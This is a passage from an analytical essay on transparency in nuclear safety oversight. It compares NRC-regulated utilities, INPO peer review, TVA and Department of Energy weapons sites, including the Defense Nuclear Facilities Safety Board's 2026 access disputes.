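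The NRC has also been trimming its reporting requirements for years. *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (NRC 2000) cut the reporting of events with little or no safety significance and extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60. In 2021 the agency considered dropping the telephone reports for events short of an emergency. The consensus among commenters was that losing these reports wouldn't harm their organizations, and several from industry said they learned mainly from the 60-day reports (NRC 2021). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has asked the NRC to eliminate what it calls administrative reporting requirements.

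The NRC has folded the project into a larger rewrite of its oversight rules that follows an executive order, and it planned to publish the final version in November 2026 (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026). In September it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

Losing the telephone reports would probably do little harm to internal transparency, since engineers at other plants can wait two months for a full explanation. Public transparency would suffer more. Reporters and neighbors can now read what a plant told the NRC the day before. Without the telephone reports, they might not learn of a forced shutdown until the written report came out, long after most people had stopped asking about it.

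### Peer review behind closed doors

The utilities responded in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it, and so does TVA. INPO collects reports of problems from its members, works out which ones matter to other plants and sends those plants recommendations. Roughly every two years, it also sends each plant a team that includes people on loan from other plants. The team watches the work, interviews staff and writes an evaluation with a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.

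INPO doesn't publish its evaluations or grades. A poor grade still has consequences, because chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. The NRC's resident inspectors can read the evaluations at the plant, but the public can't see them.

There is a good argument for the secrecy. A shift supervisor who tells an NRC inspector about a bad habit in the control room may trigger an enforcement case, and a written criticism may be used in a lawsuit years later. A visiting supervisor from another plant can't fine anyone and has probably seen the same habit at their own plant. Utilities also had less reason than rival manufacturers to hide their weaknesses from each other, because most weren't competing for customers when they founded INPO. And another accident anywhere might have closed all their plants.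 The political scientist Joseph Rees made this shared risk the theme of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, the group that had obtained the CIA's papers on the Urals explosion, asked the NRC in 1984 for copies of INPO's reports on plant events. INPO had given them to the agency voluntarily, on condition that it keep them confidential. A federal appeals court ruled for the NRC in 1992, reasoning that companies would stop volunteering information if the government had to publish it. That prediction was probably right, but the ruling leaves the public largely unable to check how effective INPO is.

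For years, INPO privately criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left. INPO's pressure worked much better once the NRC had closed the plant, which suggests that private peer review needs an outside regulator behind it.

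A single owner can also help plants share lessons. According to *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019), economists who compared France and the United States in 1993 credited France's more reliable plants partly to standard designs and a national monopoly, which made it easier to carry lessons from one site to another. From 2009 to 2018, however, American plants were available 92 percent of the time and French plants 73 percent. Reliability isn't the same as safety, and availability depends on much besides shared lessons, so these figures don't prove that INPO spreads lessons better than the French state monopoly. But they do make it hard to argue that plants need a common owner to learn from one another.

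### A hole in the reactor lid

By 2002, another investor-owned company, FirstEnergy, ran Davis-Besse. The plant was in trouble again that year, and this time its managers had misled the regulator.

Dozens of metal tubes for the control rods pass through the lid of a pressurized-water reactor. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks and collects on the lid. Early in 2001, inspectors at a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in some of these tubes. In August the NRC asked owners of similar reactors what they knew about their own tubes, and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refueling shutdown in the spring. It assured the NRC that earlier inspections had been thorough, although some of its staff knew that heavy deposits of boric acid had hidden part of the lid.

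NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then settled for a shutdown in mid-February 2002. In March, workers repairing a cracked tube found a hole about the size of a football beside it. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water, which it was not designed to do.

There had been plenty of signs of corrosion. Filters on the radiation monitors had been clogging with rust for years, and photographs from the 2000 refueling showed rust-colored deposits running down from the lid. None of this triggered the reporting rules, because nobody there had concluded that the plant had a reportable problem. INPO's visits didn't reveal the corrosion either.

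The NRC didn't handle the problem much better. Its inspector general found that the agency's wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an earlier shutdown had strongly influenced its decision to let the plant run past December. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered the plant a good performer. As in Japan, a favorable view of the operator made the regulator more lenient, even though the NRC had no duty to promote the industry.

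The consequences were much heavier than those TEPCO's people faced for hiding cracks in the same period. The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then, and FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution, admitting that employees had knowingly misled the agency. Juries convicted two former employees of making false statements. The penalties may have discouraged others, but any owner can still face the temptation that led to the lies. Shutting down early would have cost FirstEnergy money that winter, and it thought the danger was remote.

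### The Tennessee Valley Authority

TVA has no shareholders, and the president appoints its board members. It sells power to about ten million people in and around Tennessee. It faces the same NRC deadlines and fines as private owners, the same whistleblower law protects its nuclear workers, and INPO's teams visit its plants. It is also subject to freedom-of-information requests and congressional hearings, and it has had its own inspector general since 1985. The usual arguments for state ownership should therefore be at least as likely to hold at TVA as anywhere else.

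In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks around electrical cables when the flame ignited the foam packing. The fire burned for hours and disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor. Two days earlier, workers had put out a smaller fire that started the same way. Someone recorded it in the shift log, but workers kept using candles.

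Ten years later, workers at Watts Bar, a plant that TVA was finishing in Tennessee, were reporting faulty construction and reprisals against staff who complained to the NRC and members of Congress. In 1985 TVA hired an outside firm to interview the workers, and the firm collected thousands of concerns. In December, TVA's nuclear safety reviewers told an NRC commissioner that Watts Bar didn't meet federal quality requirements. The next March, TVA's new head of nuclear power, a retired admiral, told the NRC in writing that there had been no pervasive breakdown.

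TVA had by then shut down all five of its working reactors, and the NRC required its permission to restart them. The first restarted in 1988 and the last, at Browns Ferry, in 2007. These closures don't fit easily with Konisky and Teodoro's argument that a regulator can seldom credibly threaten to close a public agency. TVA could probably manage without the reactors because it had dams and coal plants, and the NRC only had to withhold its permission.

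Complaints about retaliation continued. In 2009 TVA accepted an NRC order requiring it to check planned disciplinary measures for signs of reprisal, and in 2017 the NRC issued a second order after finding that TVA hadn't fully complied with the first. In 2016 the agency wrote to TVA about a "chilled work environment" at Watts Bar, where control-room operators no longer felt free to raise safety concerns. Part of the background was a start-up in November 2015, when operators felt that managers outside the control room were pressing them to go ahead. In 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of about $900,000 over that start-up and the inaccurate information TVA had given the agency about it, and another of about $600,000 for alleged retaliation against two employees. TVA denied retaliating and asked for a hearing.

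Some private operators have records as bad as TVA's or worse. The owner of Millstone, the Connecticut plant whose treatment of whistleblowers led to the NRC's 1996 policy, pleaded guilty in 1999 to 25 felonies, including false statements to regulators, and agreed to pay $10 million. In 2010 the NRC sent San Onofre, an investor-owned plant in California, a letter much like the one it later sent to TVA's Watts Bar plant. But TVA's record on staff who raise concerns looks worse than the average private company's, because most private operators have never had a run of orders like TVA's. One federal operator is a very small sample, though, and TVA's inspector general and congressional critics may expose problems that would stay hidden at a private company.

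Public ownership may have helped with Michelson's analysis. TVA had no commercial reason to keep a supplier's weakness quiet, and its large engineering staff could study the problem. But a private utility with reactors on order would have had much the same reasons to send in the analysis, and TVA seems not to have pressed hard for an answer.

### When reactors changed hands

TVA alone is too small a sample for statistics, so the best numbers come from reactor sales. Around 2000, as many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 power reactors to merchant companies. Under the old system, regulators set a utility's prices to cover its costs. A merchant company sells power at the market price and keeps whatever is left after costs, so it has a strong reason to cut them.

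Hausman (2014) measured how much more the sold reactors improved than the others. Suppose the sold reactors went from 1.0 unplanned shutdowns a year to 0.5, while the others went from 1.0 to 0.7. The whole industry improved by 0.3, so the sale gets credit only for the remaining 0.2. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' technology and size, and used four measures of safety:

- "initiating events", which are unplanned interruptions that point to a malfunction, mostly emergency shutdowns
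- fires
- escalated enforcement actions, the NRC's response to more serious violations
- workers' exposure to radiation

All four measures fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates were noisy because such events are rare. They fell even though output at the sold plants rose by about 10 percentage points after the sales. Hausman's explanation is that merchant owners earned very large profits from a running reactor, and a safety incident could shut it down for months.

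Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, checked the result on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that competition didn't make plants visibly less safe, and that the improvement may be partly due to chance in those two years.

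Hausman named other limits. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. A plant near the end of its life might skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect. The mechanism also depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, since an owner with limited liability has too little to lose from a disaster.

The four measures differ in how much they rely on the owner's honesty. A reactor that suddenly shuts down stops supplying the electricity grid, so the owner can hardly hide it, and a reported fall in emergency shutdowns is probably real. Figures for workers' radiation doses and small fires come mostly from the plant's own records. Enforcement actions depend on what inspectors notice, and the Davis-Besse plant had a respectable record until workers found a corrosion hole in the lid of its reactor vessel.

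Hausman's study provides little evidence about government ownership because the sellers were mostly investor-owned utilities, according to the definition of these sales in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019). New York State's power authority sold two reactors to a private company, Entergy, in 2000, but two are too few to measure any effect. According to Benson, a related study of the same sales included government-owned plants in its comparison group. If Hausman's did too, some of the gap between sold and unsold reactors reflects a difference between private and public owners, but nobody could tell how much.

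### Counting violations

Konisky and Teodoro's study of environmental law compares government-owned power plants and hospitals with privately owned ones. The gaps it found are small in absolute terms because violations were uncommon. In a given year, roughly 11 percent of these facilities were out of compliance with the Clean Air Act, and about 5 percent were in serious violation. The comparison holds constant the year, the state, the facility's size and type, its recent inspections and violations, and the income and racial makeup of the surrounding county.

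The water figures are more useful for judging openness. The average utility had 0.15 health violations a year, and public ownership added about 0.02. It also had 0.69 monitoring violations a year, and public ownership added about 0.18. A dirty river may cause a health violation, but managers control whether staff take samples and report on time, so Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations the better sign of ownership's effect.

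Public bodies generally received lighter penalties, but only the difference in fines is statistically significant. Public facilities that broke air rules were 1 percent less likely than private ones to face any sanction, and public water utilities were 3 percent less likely to face formal enforcement. Konisky and Teodoro still treat the water result as support for their argument, because their data cover nearly every large utility rather than a sample. This is a weak defense, since chance affects which violations draw a penalty even when the data cover every utility.

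*Can government regulate itself?* (Teodoro and Konisky 2015), a shorter version for policymakers, attributes the gaps to politics and suggests subsidies for compliance, stronger political leadership in public agencies, different incentives for regulators, and privatization.

That explanation fits part of TVA's history. TVA resisted the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the environmental laws that got in the way of its Tellico Dam. But only 15 of the 3,102 plants in the sample belonged to the federal government, while 302 belonged to local governments, so the averages for public plants mostly describe cities. A town that can't raise its electricity rates before an election has a different problem from TVA, a federal corporation with its own revenue.

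Their theory also assumes that the regulator knows about every violation. This is reasonable for a study of punishment, but it leaves out the question of openness. An operator that successfully hid every violation would have a perfect compliance record. Compliance records can show that public utilities miss more of their reporting duties, which is evidence about how open they are with overseers and the public, but not what the missing reports would have contained or whether a manager withheld them on purpose.

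Totals of reported events are even harder to interpret. French reactor operators report about 12,000 events a year and classify 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. Almost none of them appear in the main international database, which collects serious accidents and some minor ones from many countries. Someone comparing France with another country could reach very different conclusions depending on which of the three counts they used.

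Some better evidence is already in the NRC's files. Plants must explain in their written event reports how staff discovered each failure. NRC inspection reports separate problems found by plant staff from those found by an inspector and those discovered only when something broke. An operator with a healthy safety culture should find most of its own problems. Researchers could compare the share of problems that staff found at TVA with the share at private plants of similar age and design, but neither Hausman nor Konisky and Teodoro used these figures.

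## The US nuclear weapons plants and laboratories

The NRC inspects TVA's reactors but has no authority over the plants where the US government makes its nuclear weapons. The government owns both, so the weapons plants give some idea of how a federal program behaves without an independent regulator. The weapons plants also differ from TVA in that secrecy law covers much of their work and private companies run them.

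The Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb factories in 1947, and the Department of Energy inherited them in 1977. At its height the complex had 16 major facilities and dozens of smaller ones, according to AllGov's *Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security*.

### Government plants, company operators

The AEC rarely ran a plant with its own employees. General Electric ran Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, from 1946. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and Dow Chemical ran Rocky Flats, near Denver, where workers shaped plutonium into the bomb cores called pits. The contracts were roughly alike. The government owned the land, the buildings and the plutonium, repaid the contractor's costs and usually added a fee. The contractor hired the staff and ran the work. The AEC set the production targets, wrote the safety rules,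 checked whether the contractor obeyed them and decided how much to pay it.

A company that runs a weapons plant for the government still works for money, but it escapes most of the pressures that can make a private owner careful. It has no license that a regulator could revoke. Since 1957 the government has indemnified its nuclear contractors against claims from an accident, so taxpayers would pay most of the damages. The agency could replace a bad contractor, but that would interrupt production, and the agency also wanted production to continue.

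DOE's staff are supposed to catch safety problems that its contractors miss. After Chernobyl, a National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed the reactors that made plutonium and tritium for American weapons. It concluded in 1987 that DOE relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, partly because its own staff had less technical expertise. The plants can still run with few federal officials present. When federal funding lapsed in the autumn of 2025, DOE furloughed most of the federal staff of its weapons branch, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), for the first time in recent history. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) noted in an April letter to the energy secretary that the contractors continued nuclear operations.

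### The Green Run at Hanford

Hanford's staff dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which also released radioactive iodine. Half of any iodine-131 decays every eight days, so they normally stored the fuel for about three months before dissolving it, until almost none of the iodine was left. On the night of 2 December 1949, they dissolved about a ton of fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, so a quarter of its iodine-131 remained. They also left the equipment that usually scrubbed the exhaust gases switched off. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the stack, a little under half of what escaped from Windscale.

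The release was deliberate. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the US Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The release became known as the Green Run because engineers call fuel that has barely cooled "green". The weather didn't disperse the iodine as planned. Nobody warned the people living downwind, then or afterward.

Residents learned of the Green Run in 1986, when DOE released about 19,000 pages of old Hanford records under pressure from activists and reporters in the region. The records also showed that routine operations had released far more iodine than the Green Run. Later reconstructions put the total at around 700,000 curies, most of it from the plant's first three years. A long federal study didn't find more thyroid disease among people with higher estimated doses, so the harm may have been smaller than residents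 feared, but for decades they could not make an informed choice about drinking the local milk.

The American government took 36 years to disclose the Green Run, longer than the Soviet government took to admit the explosion at Mayak. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Mayak accident was much worse and the Soviet government kept denying it after foreigners knew. Still, Hanford's neighbors had a free press and an elected Congress throughout, and neither helped them because they didn't know about the release.

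Military secrecy probably explains the early silence. Announcing the test would have told the Soviet Union how Americans planned to spy on it, and figures for iodine releases could have helped a foreign analyst estimate how much plutonium Hanford made. But some AEC officials also used classification to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. In April 1947 an AEC officer ordered staff to keep secret any document on experiments with human subjects that might upset public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A presidential committee published the order in the 1990s. The order concerned medical experiments and has no known connection to the Green Run, but it shows that fear of lawsuits, usually a private company's reason for silence, also influenced what a state program classified.

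### Rocky Flats and the FBI

On 11 September 1957 plutonium caught fire at Rocky Flats inside a glovebox, a sealed case with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. The fire destroyed the filters, and smoke carried plutonium up the stack. The AEC told local newspapers that the contamination was insignificant. An explosion at the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak and a fire at the British one at Windscale followed within thirty days. Only the British public learned much at the time about its own country's accident.

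After a much more expensive fire in May 1969, Edward Martell, a radiochemist at a research center in nearby Boulder, and some colleagues found plutonium in soil samples they took outside the plant. The AEC confirmed the finding, and in trying to reassure people about the recent fire, it revealed two other releases. It explained that most of the plutonium had come from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked for years in an open yard, and some had come from the 1957 fire.

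The AEC and DOE long treated their weapons sites as exempt from most environmental law. In 1984, in a case about a weapons plant in Tennessee, a federal court ruled that DOE had to obey the hazardous-waste law. This gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state governments, which enforce that law, authority over at least the plants' chemical waste. On 6 June 1989 FBI and EPA agents searched Rocky Flats, after telling its managers that they were coming to discuss a terrorist threat. The FBI's affidavit for the search cited an internal DOE memo from 1986 that acknowledged that some of the plant's waste facilities were illegal, but DOE had not stopped the violations.

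Rockwell, which had taken over from Dow in 1975, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Members of the grand jury wanted to charge individuals at both Rockwell and DOE, but the prosecutors refused. Congress's auditors had reported in 1989 that DOE's bonuses to Rockwell didn't adequately reflect its safety and environmental problems.

Konisky and Teodoro argued that regulators find it awkward to punish a public agency. Under the contractor model, prosecutors could punish a company instead, while the officials whose department owned the plant, paid the bonuses and enforced the safety rules went unpunished. The raid on Rocky Flats suggests that one part of a government can expose another if the law gives it jurisdiction. The agents had jurisdiction over waste and water pollution, but they couldn't have raided the plant for breaking DOE's nuclear safety rules,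 because only DOE enforced those.

### A board that can only advise

By then Congress had created the Safety Board, in September 1988. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the Board's origins to a time when the Cold War was winding down, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had shaken public trust, and lawmakers doubted that DOE could keep its plants safe without outside oversight. GAO suggests that Congress may in effect have been acknowledging that an agency overseeing itself might put output ahead of safety.

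Within days of the law's passage, congressional committees published a 1985 memo by a DuPont scientist listing thirty serious incidents since 1957 at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, which DuPont ran for the government. DuPont said it had reported them to the AEC's local office, but DOE headquarters said the news had never reached Washington. If both were right, the contractor had been open with its overseer, and the information had stopped at the local office.

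The Board has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, and a staff of about 110. Its powers are these:

- It can inspect sites, read documents and question staff. The law obliges DOE and its contractors to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary for its work.
- It can investigate events, hold hearings, and require DOE to send it reports by a deadline.
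- It can send the energy secretary formal recommendations, which it must publish. The secretary must answer in writing but may reject them.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can't write rules, fine anyone or close a plant. The law also excludes the Navy's reactor program and the design safety of the weapons themselves from its oversight. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended putting DOE's nuclear sites under outside regulation. DOE tested NRC oversight at a few sites and dropped the idea in 1999.

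The Board oversees roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites write weekly reports on what they have seen, and engineers write monthly reports on each of the other five. The Board posts these reports on its website without classified details, and they are a rare source of regular news from inside the weapons complex.

In August 2026, for example, the government's underground dump for weapons waste in New Mexico narrowly avoided two accidents. The Board's staff described them in a September report, which the trade press covered in October (ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026)). The public learned of these near misses, which are precursors to accidents, within about two months.

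The Board also finds problems in plans before anyone gets hurt. It objected when the designers of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their senses and leave before receiving any dose. At Los Alamos, it found that the safety analysis for moving radioactive material around the site left out accidents such as a truck going off a steep cliff.

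Reviews in 2018 found the Board's members feuding and its staff demoralized, and the Board hasn't had all five members since 2017.

### The fight over Order 140.1

For about two decades, DOE's staff dealt with the Board under a manual that the two agencies first developed together in 1996. In May 2018 DOE replaced it with Order 140.1. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) describes what followed. Dan Brouillette, the deputy energy secretary, told a hearing that the manual was outdated and had blurred the difference between DOE, which owns, operates and regulates its plants, and outside advisers such as the Board. DOE considered the order an internal document, so the two agencies didn't write it jointly.

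The order did much more than clarify roles. Clear roles are a reasonable aim, because it is hard to say who is responsible for a bad decision if plant managers treat an adviser's remarks as orders. But the order also restricted which information the Board could have, including draft documents, and sharply limited its dealings with contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. The Board's chairman objected that it also excluded workers on the sites from the Board's oversight. In 2012, the Board had urged DOE to decontaminate a Savannah River building where a fire could expose more than 1,000 workers to radiation. ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety Board Slams Energy Department Plan to Weaken Oversight* (2018) pointed out that such advice could now count as outside the Board's scope.

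The dispute took nearly four years to settle:

1. In September 2018 the Board's chairman told the energy secretary that the order improperly weakened the Board. In December the secretary replied that it didn't hinder the Board's work.
2. In December 2019 Congress changed the law. The Board's mission now explicitly covered workers. The secretary could refuse access only to a person who lacked the right security clearance or didn't need the access for their duties. Congress also confirmed that the Board could see internal deliberations, but barred it from publishing them.
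3. In June 2020 DOE issued a revised order, 140.1A.
4. In October 2020 GAO reported that the original order had conflicted with the law even before Congress changed it. The revision, in GAO's view, hadn't resolved the Board's worry that a secretary might read the power to refuse too broadly. GAO recommended a written agreement, and both agencies accepted. It also recommended better training on the new order, which DOE declined.
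5. In February 2022 the two agencies signed the agreement, and a supplement followed by June.

It seemed to work at first. The Board reported no refusals in the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022). On 1 July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) again reported none to Congress for the previous six months.

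### Eight refusals in six months

The Board had already lost its three-member quorum when its chair's term ended in January 2025. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left on 18 October, and Patricia Lee became the only member. Malone blamed both administrations in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, and the Board had also lacked a quorum for nine months under President Biden. Once it has gone a year without a quorum, the Board can do little more than offer DOE nonbinding advice. According to Shetty (2025) in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, Summers delegated some powers to the staff before he left, including the power to demand reports. In a farewell letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reminded the energy secretary that DOE must cooperate and that the Board must list any refusals for Congress twice a year.

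The next such list, in January 2026, was still empty, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) used it to complain about delays. One serious delay involved an underground laboratory in Nevada that NNSA is building up for subcritical experiments, in which scientists use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection there, during which NNSA's leaders conditionally exempted the laboratory from DOE's rules on fire suppression and the safety of people underground. NNSA's own expert analysis had found that an exemption wasn't technically justifiable. NNSA hadn't formally refused the Board anything, but it made the decision before the Board could comment.

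The open refusals began on 28 January 2026. In July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight of them for Congress and said its difficulties with access were the worst in its history.

| What the Board wanted | NNSA's stated reason for refusing |
| --- | --- |
| To listen to a regular safety call between NNSA and its sites | The call is only for NNSA staff and contractors |
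| Safety and operations reports from the Nevada site | None at first, then sent with parts blacked out as not about defense nuclear facilities |
| The schedule of safety analyses in Nevada | The same |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12, the Tennessee uranium plant | They contain internal deliberations |
| To watch meetings that plan repairs and upgrades at each site | They cover early decisions and largely other kinds of buildings |
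| The expert reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble warheads and take them apart | They are strictly for internal use |
| To watch meetings that plan subcritical experiments | An internal review decided against inviting the Board |
| The schedule of subcritical experiments | It goes beyond the Board's mission |

Some of these refusals are partial. For instance, NNSA still sends the Board the slides from the safety call, but they leave out much of what people say. NNSA uses the call to pass safety lessons between sites. Contractors' employees may take part, but the Board may not, even though it is a government agency with a legal right of access.

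Four of the eight refusals concern only the Nevada site. The Board has no resident inspector there, so its staff in Washington relied on reports, schedules and databases to monitor the site. In February, NNSA also cut off the staff's access to the databases without telling them. The Board could lose track of work in Nevada much more easily than at a site where its own engineers are based.

The request about electrical testers at Pantex isn't among the eight, because NNSA never formally refused it. Workers use these testers on nuclear explosives while assembling, taking apart and refurbishing warheads, when stray electrical energy is a danger. The testers also check that some of a weapon's safety components work. The Board asked for 33 documents about them. NNSA staff met the Board's reviewers in January and February, then paused their cooperation on 11 March while they considered whether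 the review was within the Board's legal authority. They still hadn't answered by July, and the Board couldn't complete the review. The Board counts this request and eight other overdue ones as refusals in practice.

### Whose judgment counts

DOE gave its reasons in a memo dated 10 March 2026, which two senior officials sent to field office managers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached the memo to a letter of protest in April. The officials wrote that DOE recognized its duty to help the Board, but that field offices had complained that Board staff asked for more than the law allowed. They pointed out that the Board is "not a regulatory body with enforcement powers" and has no authority over buildings that aren't defense nuclear facilities. They told managers not to hand over draft rules or internal deliberations, and to send any doubtful request to headquarters instead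 of granting it.

The officials were right that the Board can only advise and has a limited remit, but their case for restricting its access is much weaker. The law entitles the Board to the access it considers necessary. Congress had already settled the question of internal deliberations in 2019, after DOE made the same argument for Order 140.1. The officials also cited the sentence in the law that excludes "functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's work, but left out the next one, which gives the Board access to any weapons information it needs for the rest of its job. According to the Board, Congress always meant that job to include the safety of assembly work at Pantex.

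A better argument for limiting access, which the officials didn't quite make, is that a plant manager may speak less frankly on a safety call if the Board's staff are listening, because the Board also publishes reports about DOE's sites. INPO keeps its evaluations of power plants secret for a similar reason. But the law already forbids the Board to publish internal deliberations, and INPO's private reviews work alongside the NRC, which can close a plant. The weapons sites have no such regulator to step in if private discussions fail.

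The Board also reported that some career officials had cited its lack of a quorum to excuse DOE's failure to answer letters. The law does not make DOE's replies conditional on a quorum. Only months earlier, DOE officials had told GAO that the Board's membership didn't affect their day-to-day dealings with it.

A utility that turned away an NRC inspector would risk its license, but when DOE turns away the Board, the Board's staff can write to the energy secretary and its member can write to Congress. Even a strong legal right of access therefore depends on DOE's goodwill. The president appoints both the energy secretary and the Board, and so can leave the Board short of members and decline to overrule DOE when it shuts the Board out. DOE did cooperate for most of three decades, as the Board says, but it needed no new legal powers to stop.

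### What changed after July

The secretary hadn't answered the April letter when the Board reported to Congress on 10 July. A few days later, DOE didn't immediately respond to a reporter's questions either (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says*, 2026). In late November, the Board still lacked full access in Nevada (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026).

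DOE has been rewriting its own safety rules. It relaxed radiation exposure limits in 2026, according to a Seattle Times article excerpted in SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026). On 13 August it announced the first results of a wider effort, originally called Project Velocity. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) says the aim is to free scientists from outdated and duplicative requirements while keeping rigorous safety standards. An earlier news article, reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the weapons program, described the purpose as speeding up weapons work by rewriting the rules on safety, construction and oversight. Both descriptions could be accurate. GAO and others have complained for decades that DOE has too many overlapping rules.

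ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) gives about 58 revised or canceled directives. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund DOE, count 50 in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They say the changes eliminate standardized reporting of incidents and injuries across DOE's sites.

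The Department of Energy's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017) required sites to notify the department (DOE) of events that could harm workers, the public or the environment, partly so that sites could learn from each other. This order was the weapons complex's nearest equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's event reports. *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, part of the contract for Fermilab, a DOE physics laboratory in Illinois, lists the order as removed on 18 August 2026. Fermilab doesn't make weapons, and its contract may have gained some substitute, so this is only weak evidence of what has happened at the weapons plants. If the companies running the plants no longer had to report incidents in a standard form, DOE would find it harder to notice the same fault at two sites, even if the companies still reported every incident.

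Local oversight has shrunk too. In August DOE cut down the Hanford Advisory Board, through which local governments, tribes and other groups advise it on the cleanup. A spokesperson said members would now represent the community as individuals, which would broaden opportunities for local people. Nikolas Peterson, who runs the watchdog group Hanford Challenge, said the change guts transparency (OPB's *US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board* (2026)).

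On 28 October a fire broke out in the laboratory at Savannah River, and the site declared an emergency. *Emergency declared at South Carolina nuclear site after lab fire* (Hallas, 2026) reported that the site's managers said the fire was out. SRS Watch, a local campaign group, wrote that the Board had warned about fire suppression there and that the site was keeping silent about the Board's recommendations. The public heard about the fire within hours, but the site's handling of the warning is better evidence of how DOE treats its overseer.

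### How outsiders found out

Almost all the evidence for the 2026 refusals comes from the government. Congress requires the Board to list refusals twice a year, and the Board publishes the dates, the documents it asked for and DOE's explanations. GAO investigated Order 140.1 because congressional committees asked it to. DOE must also send Congress its own annual account of its dealings with the Board, most recently *FY 2025 DOE Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). A private company that stopped answering a safety adviser's letters would not have to publish such a list. Citizens also got the Hanford records by requesting them from a government agency, which they couldn't have done with General Electric's records.

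This is an advantage of state ownership, at least where the legislature can challenge the executive. It worked in 2019, when Congress changed the law within about 19 months of Order 140.1. But disclosure alone doesn't make DOE act. GAO can't order DOE to do anything, and Tom Carpenter, then the director of Hanford Challenge, described a cycle in which GAO issues a warning, DOE promises to act and fails to, and everyone moves on until the next report (Public News Service (2020)). Disclosure also doesn't help with information the Board can no longer get. The Board could list in its July report the meetings its staff had missed, but it couldn't tell Congress what people had said there.

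Murray and Kaptur belong to the minority party in their chambers, so they couldn't compel DOE to testify. On 20 November they asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate who wrote the new directives and whether contractors drafted any of the language. They wanted a briefing on the planned review within 30 days.

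## The Energy Department's reactor pilot program, 2025 to 2026

A year before DOE cut the directives at its laboratories, it wrote new safety rules for start-ups building small test reactors with private money. Like private utilities, the start-ups own their reactors, but they answer to DOE instead of the NRC, so the program is a fairly direct test of how the overseer affects openness. The test is imperfect because the start-ups' reactors are tiny, experimental and subject to a political deadline.

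### Why the NRC lost the job

President Trump created the program in an executive order of 23 May 2025, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). He told the energy secretary to approve at least three reactors, with the goal of all three reaching criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday.

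When Congress split the AEC, it left the research and weapons reactors that DOE now owns outside the NRC's authority. Trump's argument for putting privately built reactors in DOE's group went like this:

1. The NRC licenses reactors meant to demonstrate that a design is suitable for commercial use.
2. With rare exceptions, nobody has yet deployed an advanced reactor in America. Testing one therefore shows whether the technology works at all, which is research.
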